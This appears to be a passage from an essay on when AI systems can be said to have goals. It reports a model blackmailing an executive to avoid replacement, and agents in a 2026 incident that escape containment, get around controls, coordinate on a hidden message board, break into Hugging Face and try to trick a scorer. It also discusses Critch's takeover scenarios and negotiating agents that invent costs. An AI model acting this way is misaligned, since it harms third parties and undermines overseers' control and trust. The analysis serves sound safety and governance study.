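An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent under this definition, and so does a rock. Hägele and colleagues can reply that a rock has no score until somebody specifies what it is supposed to do, and that they were interested in capable systems. But the example shows that consistent errors are not evidence of a wrong goal, since a program can make the same error every time it converts inches to centimetres without having any goal.

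Inconsistent errors are not good evidence that a model has no goal. Suppose a model chooses the right answer A in nine runs out of ten and B in the other. The squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18, so its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 0.9. If a model is right in a share p of its runs and makes the same error in all the others, the squared-error formula gives an error-incoherence of exactly p. A model that pays the correct supplier in 99% of runs and the same fraudster in the rest would therefore score 0.99. We would want to know what was different about the runs in which it paid the fraudster before calling those payments accidents.

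The critique made a similar point with a model whose variance is a thousand times its bias. Such a model has very high error-incoherence, but that is no reassurance about what it will do when it goes wrong. A reader commented that acting at random can be the best strategy. A footballer who always aims penalties at the same corner soon stops scoring, so one who wants to score varies the corner unpredictably.

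Another problem, according to the critique, was that the study's choice of tasks more or less assumes that models don't hide their goals. A model secretly waiting for access to a bank account would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so its answers would contain no sign of its plan. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

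The critique also argued that the results tend to show errors becoming more consistent as models get larger, rather than less. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, larger models made more consistent errors in four out of five groups of questions, and less consistent errors only in the hardest group. The researchers' revised summary describes the relationship between size and consistency as inconsistent, which seems fair.

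One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout but still concludes that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the errors of some 2025 models varied more between runs when the runs were long. This can help an engineer decide whether averaging several runs would reduce errors. To find out whether a system has a goal, she would also have to block its routes to the suspected goal and change its incentives.

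### The dispute over "scheming"

Researchers who do change the incentives still disagree about how to describe the results. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 language models from several developers into fictional companies and gave each one a harmless business goal and access to the company's e-mail. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the e-mails that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

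Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that he was largely imitating his teachers.

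Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, risks repeating these mistakes. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes results in terms that assume a human-like mind. They ask for proper controls and plainer descriptions. They criticize the quality of the evidence but don't claim to have shown that models can't scheme.

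A plain description of the Anthropic result is that in 96% of runs, the model sent an e-mail threatening to reveal the executive's affair. Someone who says that the model schemed also predicts that it would look for another way to stay in use if the executive had no affair to hide, leave him alone if he cancelled the replacement, and try to conceal what it was doing from anyone who might stop it.

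Lynch and colleagues separated the threat of replacement from the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and found that either could be enough to produce misconduct. It is harder to rule out that the models were continuing a familiar kind of story. A model trained on a lot of fiction might produce blackmail because an affair and a deadline in the same inbox suggest that plot. Researchers could test this by burying the affair among a hundred other secrets, or by giving the model an honest way to object to its replacement and seeing whether it used that first.

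One of their findings counts somewhat against the story explanation. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If the model were only playing along with a story, we would expect it to use blackmail more often when it thought it was in a test. But the researchers didn't decide which runs would seem real to the model, and whatever made it suspicious in some runs might also have made it more careful. Deliberately varying the clues would be better.

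The critics are right that the word "scheming" adds nothing to a single striking transcript. But our using the word for people doesn't by itself make it wrong for an AI system. On Dennett's view, it would be the right description if the further predictions it implies came true. A researcher who refused to use it would then have a longer explanation that predicted less.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

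In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 communicated on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Most of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

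Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's early explanation that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI called the models' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, and said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Two of the researchers were from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one was from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

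Their explanation accounts for why the agents continued after they knew how to produce the required answers, which the search for answers doesn't. The test's designers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible by the one permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the answers. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped then. They continued because they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

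The two accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass. But "solving the evaluation" can mean doing the task or getting a pass mark. Nobody could do the task as set, so an agent could get the mark only by cheating. The phrase makes the agents sound more faithful to their instructions than they were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says more clearly that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

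Fortune also wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, but an agent can deliberately break into a system without trying to damage it. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that they realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical. The agents joined in because they thought the research on the scorer would be useful to everyone on the board, and they tended to help their "peers".

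### Applying the tests to the incident

OpenAI had blocked the agents' routes several times, and they had found others. In May, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It went beyond reporting the problem and spent a long time trying to get to the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended. At the beginning of July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It shut that system down, added restrictions and restarted the tests. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages for one another. On 9 July, OpenAI's controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet, and the agent got around them.

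We would expect this kind of behaviour from agents with goals, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated faults had produced it. Habit may explain part of it. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already using an earlier message board, so the agents may have learned to look for one. But with only a fixed routine, they would not have known what to do when the old method stopped working.

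The repetition test is harder to apply. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. This is weaker evidence of a shared tendency than it may seem, because the agents were reading one another's messages and so were not acting independently. The earlier cases in May are better evidence, because the first agents to look for forbidden routes had no others to copy.

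The attack also illustrates why high error-incoherence is a weak sign that a system has no goal. If we treated all the agents that OpenAI launched as repeated runs of one task, with joining the attack as the only possible error, well over nine-tenths of the runs would be correct, and the squared-error formula would give an error-incoherence above 0.9. Yet the agents that joined the attack worked towards the same end for days.

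Nobody ran a controlled test with the incentive removed. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which fits the idea that they were seeking a passing score they couldn't get honestly. Activity against Hugging Face dropped on 12 July, after the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer. But many of the runs had also ended by then, including those of the agents that coordinated the attack.

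A proper experiment would give new agents the same impossible tasks and promise full marks for correctly reporting that the task is impossible. If they still attacked other systems, a pass mark was not their goal. The original instructions told the agents to use only the permitted method and warned that any other would fail. An agent might read this as a description of how the scorer works rather than as a prohibition. Stating the rule more plainly, with a reason, would help show whether the agents misunderstood the limit or ignored it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such experiments because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either.

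Even if the agents wanted to pass, that doesn't explain why some of them ran experiments to get information for the others when doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. Other agents had recruited them for this, often choosing ones that had little time left or had already spoiled their own attempt. Wijk and colleagues report a researcher's suggestion that training to cooperate could have played a part. Each agent may have had some tendency to help, or the goal may have belonged to the group, as it might with the copies that searched for a tenant's flat.

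Levine uses the incident to argue that the intentional stance is becoming useful for AI agents, and says that another AI agent, not a human, gave the agents the goal of hacking the site. Another agent did suggest that target, but the agents accepted the suggestion because it served an aim they already had, and they had that aim because people had given them a test to pass.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning has limits. The investigators spent six days on an enormous quantity of text and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. An agent's account of its own reasons may also be wrong, as were the accounts of people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they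 hadn't chosen. The conclusion about the scorer is more secure than most because it also explains what the agents did after they had the answers.

### A false belief about the scorer or the target

Wijk and colleagues say the scorer did not check the agents' records in the way the agents believed. If somebody had told the agents this, they would have had much less reason to investigate the scorer and might not have attacked Hugging Face. They would probably have submitted the answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI might then have recorded an excellent result, and the agents would still have had the goal of passing by any available method. Correcting a false belief can therefore prevent an incident without correcting the goal behind it.

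In July 2026, the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. The company said the evaluations were misconfigured. This describes a design fault and explains how the models could reach real targets, but it doesn't settle what the models were trying to do or what they thought the targets were.

A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise has a false belief, like the drone with the wrong map, and may be pursuing exactly the goal its developers gave it. The obvious test is to repeat the exercise safely with clear evidence that the target is real. If the model stops, it probably had the right goal and the wrong information. If it notes the evidence and continues, the misconfiguration made the action possible but doesn't explain why the model took it. In an intermediate case, the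 model has reason to suspect that the target is real but never checks. That might be carelessness, or it might come from training that rewarded finishing the exercise and never rewarded stopping to ask.

### When both descriptions are true

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Its plan of action addresses both, with stronger containment and monitoring, changes to how it trains its models, and a better procedure for responding to incidents.

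The agentive description answers the question of why the agents kept looking for a way out. They wanted to pass and thought they had to trick the scorer. The non-agentive description answers the question of how they managed it, which was through weaknesses in the systems that were supposed to contain them. If the agents had not wanted anything outside, the weaknesses might have stayed unnoticed for years. If the containment had held, the same agents with the same goal would have spent the week failing a test. Which of the two we mention first depends on whether we are training the next model or building the next test environment. (Who should answer for the incident is a separate matter.)

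The descriptions can also be true of the same event at different levels, as with the chess program and its rook. Suppose the shop's engineers find that training rewarded their agent whenever it closed a complaint. That explains where the agent's goal came from, and they should still expect the agent to look for a way around a missing button.

Sometimes, though, the engineers have to choose between the two explanations. Suppose they correct how the agent reads dates and leave its score unchanged. If it stops closing complaints early, even when it easily could, the engineer who thought it wanted a high score was wrong. If it instead starts moving complaints to a colleague's list, the date error wasn't the only problem.

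## Harm and responsibility when no single agent intends the outcome

Correcting one shop's complaints agent won't help much if the way shops compete causes the problem. Suppose a comparison website ranks shops by how quickly they close complaints. A shop whose manager spends an hour with each angry customer drops down the list and loses sales. After a few years, most of the shops still in business close complaints too early, some using software and some using clerks. Customers get worse service, although no manager, clerk or program was trying to make it worse.

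### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls a process a "robust agent-agnostic process" if it tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and he catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still gets there. Critch adds that changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping just one of them away from the restaurant.

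His main example is a story about automated companies that ends in human extinction:

1. Several software companies sell AI assistants that study a business's cash flow and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, which pushes the rest to automate.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster, and increasingly with one another. Together they can build almost anything without outside help. Critch calls this network the production web.
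4. One company develops an assistant that writes software, including better versions of the management assistant. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous payments.
5. People enjoy a wealth of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.
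6. Eventually the companies no longer need to keep people content. They use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the assistants replace engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original the companies abandon banks for digital currencies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The ending is the same because in every version competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, in which competition removes whatever slows production, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it drifts.

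Putting a person in charge of a process doesn't necessarily stop it from causing harm that no one intends. Critch imagines two countries that each threaten total retaliation to deter an attack. In one version, a computer launches the retaliation automatically, and in the other, officers have orders to launch it whenever the warning system reports an attack. A false alarm starts the same war in both versions. We can call the war an accident, since better sensors would make it less likely, but the policy of mutual threats also helps cause it.

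These thought experiments show that such processes are conceivable, not that they are likely. The production web is also a flawed example of harm that nobody intended. Critch says the companies' true objectives are large networks of numbers, which training adjusted early on to produce good business practices. That sounds like ordinary misalignment, in which the AI systems running the companies have the wrong goals.

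Suppose an automated chief executive does whatever its board tells it to and checks its plans with the board every Monday. A rival company drops its Monday meetings and starts winning contracts. The board then tells its own chief executive to act without asking, even though the chief executive has warned that it will sometimes make choices the board wouldn't have made. Competition leads every board to give up the meetings, although each would prefer that all of them kept meeting.

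### What calling the web an agent would add

Critch offers two explanations of the human extinction in his story. The first is that many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible. The second is that competitive pressure gradually removed people from control and then drove them extinct. He thinks the two are compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body, but suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against harming humanity, and the second suggests easing the competitive pressure on all of them. He thinks we probably need both.

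Saying that the web itself wanted to produce as much as possible would be a further step. Critch mentions a loose definition of "agent" that would cover such processes, but he expects it to cause more confusion than it is worth. On Dennett's view, we should ask what the extra description lets us predict. If the web wants to produce as much as possible, closing one mine should lead to the opening of another. But we can already predict that from competition, since whoever opens the next mine makes money.

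The predictions differ when something would help the whole web but cost one member money. Suppose governments plan a law that will halve production in two years. An agent that wanted production would spend money now to stop the law. Companies that merely compete would each prefer that the others pay, so we should expect weaker opposition from them. In a faster version of Critch's story, however, one automated organisation builds free houses for people, and others subsidise it because public goodwill helps them all. If the organisations kept funding common benefits like this while members came and went, the web would start to look like a group agent.

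Calling it an agent before then hides the places where people could intervene. We can't bargain with competitive pressure or threaten it, as we could with an agent. The description also hides differences between the members. One company's board, for example, might gladly accept a limit if its rivals had to accept it too.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues described a similar drift across whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), they argue that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems become more capable than human experts in many connected areas.

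The argument's premise is that societies have served people partly because they needed them. In the economy, employers replace workers with AI systems, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work would have died out, but that limit disappears once their work isn't needed. In politics, a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and AI systems may run an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have little say.

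The losses can reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs them is less likely to protect their jobs. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, unlike the danger Bostrom described. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI risks by their causes and classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents.

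### Whether competent agents would notice and coordinate

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops the obvious objection that people would see this coming and stop it, especially with help from well-aligned AI systems. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people control them. Truthful assistants would tell these leaders where they were heading. The leaders would also expect to deal with one another repeatedly, which would give them a reason to cooperate even when one of them could gain from cheating once. Even if wages vanished, shareholders would still have an income, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned.

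The essay concludes that, without misalignment, it is likelier that a few people end up with most of the power than that everyone loses it. It estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This estimate is a guess, from what the essay calls very rough notes.

Even if the guess is right, most people could lose their power through a process that nobody intended. The essay accepts that a small elite might gain control without trying to, by letting markets and culture take their course.

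The assumption about truthful assistants is also questionable. The essay describes a world in which customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so fewer and fewer people use the truthful kind. Noticing the problem may not be enough. In one version of the production web, people ask their governments to shut it down, but the governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war. Companies that wanted to slow down together might need a government's help, because competition law often forbids rivals to agree to produce less.

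Jedlička objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who organise against it. He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise lead to strikes, bans or new political parties long before anyone had lost it. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from such conflict, not only from the AI systems themselves.

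He uses historical comparisons to illustrate patterns and doesn't claim that AI will repeat them, so they can't show that resistance would succeed. But they make it less plausible that a whole society would drift into disaster without resistance. How hard such a process is to stop depends on the people in it. The walkers trust one another and all want to eat, so they will turn back if one of them remembers that the restaurant is closed on Mondays. Two countries that suspect each other of cheating will find it harder to stop.

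### Whether corporations are already misaligned agents

Some people argue that corporations are already misaligned artificial agents. Developers train a model by rewarding something they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. Shareholders similarly reward managers for raising the share price, even though they also care about other things, such as whether the company pollutes their water. A model may learn to trick its scorer, and a company may learn to satisfy inspectors without cleaning anything up. Big companies also know more than any one person and are hard to shut down. Proponents of this argument conclude that if we can't control corporations, we shouldn't expect to control AI systems that are even smarter.

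Part of the analogy between companies and misaligned AI requires companies to have goals of their own. Suppose ten textile mills empty their dye into a river. If each mill aims to make money, it will respond to a ban on one dye by looking for another cheap dye that the ban doesn't cover. The same behaviour makes misaligned AI worrying. But if each mill followed a fixed recipe, and mills with cleaner, more expensive recipes had gone bankrupt, market selection would explain the pollution, just as it can explain thrift in firms that don't try to be thrifty.

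We can often tell selection from deliberate choice by how quickly the mills change. Selection happens as some mills close and others open, which takes years. If the price of a dye doubles and all ten mills switch to another within a month without any closing, somebody is choosing means to an end. If the mills also lobby against a ban that no parliament has passed yet, past bankruptcies can hardly explain it. A real industry would probably have both selection and deliberate choice, along with mills that copy a successful rival without knowing why it succeeds.

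If one mill is unusually determined to pollute, a government may be able to reduce pollution by fining that mill or replacing its managers. But if the market favours polluters, punishing one mill will send its orders to another that pollutes just as much, so the government has to regulate every mill that sells to the same customers.

The analogy also leaves out how much companies depend on people. An accountant can refuse to sign false accounts, and an engineer can tell a newspaper that the company is polluting a river. A company run by AI systems might lose these checks, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to that case. Automated companies might therefore behave badly even if today's companies behave tolerably well. If market selection is what makes today's companies behave badly, their behavior is not evidence that AI systems will have bad goals.

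### What "the system decided" leaves out

When one of these systems harms someone, the victim will want to know who is responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to laws that refer to AI systems "making" decisions, because this blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it. Suppose a bank's program gives a loan applicant a score of 540, and the bank refuses everyone below 600. Saying "The AI turned her down" leaves out the people who chose the training data, set the cutoff at 600 and decided that nobody would review the refusals.

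Brookings recommends that laws use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for the system and keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has a legal effect. A law that says AI verifies people's identity should instead name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match. Like Timaite and Castelle, Brookings thinks companies gain from the vaguer wording because it leaves responsibility less clear than if they had to say that they configured, tested and sold a program with known limitations.

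This is good advice for drafting laws, but Brookings' evidence doesn't fully support its worry that courts will excuse the companies. The research it describes is mostly about users, who trust systems more when they seem human. Brookings also claims that AI systems have no intentions or understanding, but its advice doesn't depend on that claim. The bank is answerable for its threshold whether or not its program has goals.

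The recommended verbs also describe a loan-scoring system better than they describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Someone who read that the agents "ranked possible actions" would not have learned that they would look for another way out when the first one closed.

### Why the law might need artificial intent

Gervais and Nay warn in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that if courts treat an AI system's behaviour as legally meaningless, everyone involved can use the system's autonomy as an excuse. The developer can say it didn't choose the harmful act, the company that deployed the system can say it didn't foresee the act, and the user can say they didn't ask for it.

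On one view, the law has always used intent for more than describing what is in somebody's mind, including to decide which promises are binding. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said afterwards that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American statutes also allow "electronic agents" to form contracts when nobody reviews the deal, because somebody chose to use the program for that purpose.

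Criminal courts use intent to assign blame and usually infer it from conduct. Intent is also a sign that conduct is especially risky. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, a person can count as intending an injury he didn't want if he knew it was substantially certain to follow.

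Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as evidence of intent. In the first, an agent had to set up a web server while files went missing and permissions failed. It sometimes gave up, but in fifty trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred trials. They invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. The tasks were artificial, and Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human guidance, so the results need independent confirmation.

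If the results hold up, they matter mainly for what people should have foreseen. A person is reckless under the Model Penal Code if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that knows its negotiating agent invents costs can't plausibly call the next invented cost an accident. Describing the system as an agent may also widen what the company should expect. From a record of invented costs, the company should expect more of them, but if the agent will say whatever gets a better price, the company should also worry about what the agent tells customers about the goods. Describing a system as an agent can therefore make the people behind it more responsible, whereas Brookings fears it will make them less responsible.

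Courts can often hold people responsible without attributing intent to an AI system. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a user who took his own life after conversations with a chatbot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to treat the case as only about protected speech. According to Gervais and Nay, the court focused on how the defendants had designed the chatbot and what they could have foreseen, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. This early ruling let the case continue but did not find anyone liable.

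Artificial intent would be more useful in a case of fraud, which normally requires a knowingly false statement. If a company's AI agent invents a budget limit while negotiating a purchase and no employee knows, the seller may struggle to show that anyone lied. Gervais and Nay would treat the agent's conduct as the company's, much as the law already holds an employer liable for misrepresentations that a human agent makes within his authority.

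### Who pays and who is blamed

American courts have been able to convict companies of crimes since at least 1909, when the Supreme Court decided a case about a railway. They can treat one employee's state of mind as the company's, or add together what several employees know. Suppose one bank clerk knows that a customer has withdrawn a large sum in small amounts, and another knows that the bank must report such withdrawals. A court may conclude that the bank knew it had to make a report, although neither clerk did. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction. Someone who agrees with List and Pettit that companies really have beliefs could accept the same verdict for a different reason.

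Neither view determines who bears the consequences. The company pays the fine, but the loss may fall on shareholders who knew nothing about the withdrawals, and prosecutors may also charge a manager. In other cases, too, the agent whose goals explain the act is often not the one who pays. The table gives typical results in American law, which vary with the facts and the state. The last row follows Gervais and Nay's proposal.

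| What happened | Whose goals explain it | Who usually pays | Who may be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog with a history of biting attacks a visitor | The dog's | Its owner | The owner, for letting it loose |
| A baker's driver speeds to finish his deliveries and hits a cyclist | The driver's | The baker | The driver |
| A company bribes an official to win a contract | The company's or its managers' | The company | The company, the managers or both |
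| A company's AI agent lies to a supplier to get a lower price | Perhaps the AI agent's | The company | Anyone who knew of the risk and ignored it |

Gervais and Nay separate three questions: whether something is a legal person, to whom the law should attribute its behaviour, and how the law should manage the risk and compensate victims. They oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because nobody can punish or shame an AI system and any money would have to come from its developer or deployer. A company can pay a fine because the law lets it own property, which has little to do with whether it has goals. A dormant company with a million dollars in the bank can pay damages, but a penniless adult can't, despite certainly being an agent.

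Gervais and Nay report that in several American states an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human supervision. Someone harmed by such a company could sue it, since the company is a legal person. But if the company had no money, the victim would get nothing unless the law had required it to buy insurance or allowed claims against the people behind it.

The production web would be harder for the courts, because there may be no unlawful act. Each company sells cheap goods and treats its departing workers generously. Critch points out that American competition law judges companies largely by whether consumers benefit, and consumers in his story do benefit for a long time. Blaming each board for its share of the result wouldn't help, because a board that slows down alone will lose its business. A government could still set a limit for all the companies at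 once, as it could for the mills on the river, without first finding anyone guilty.
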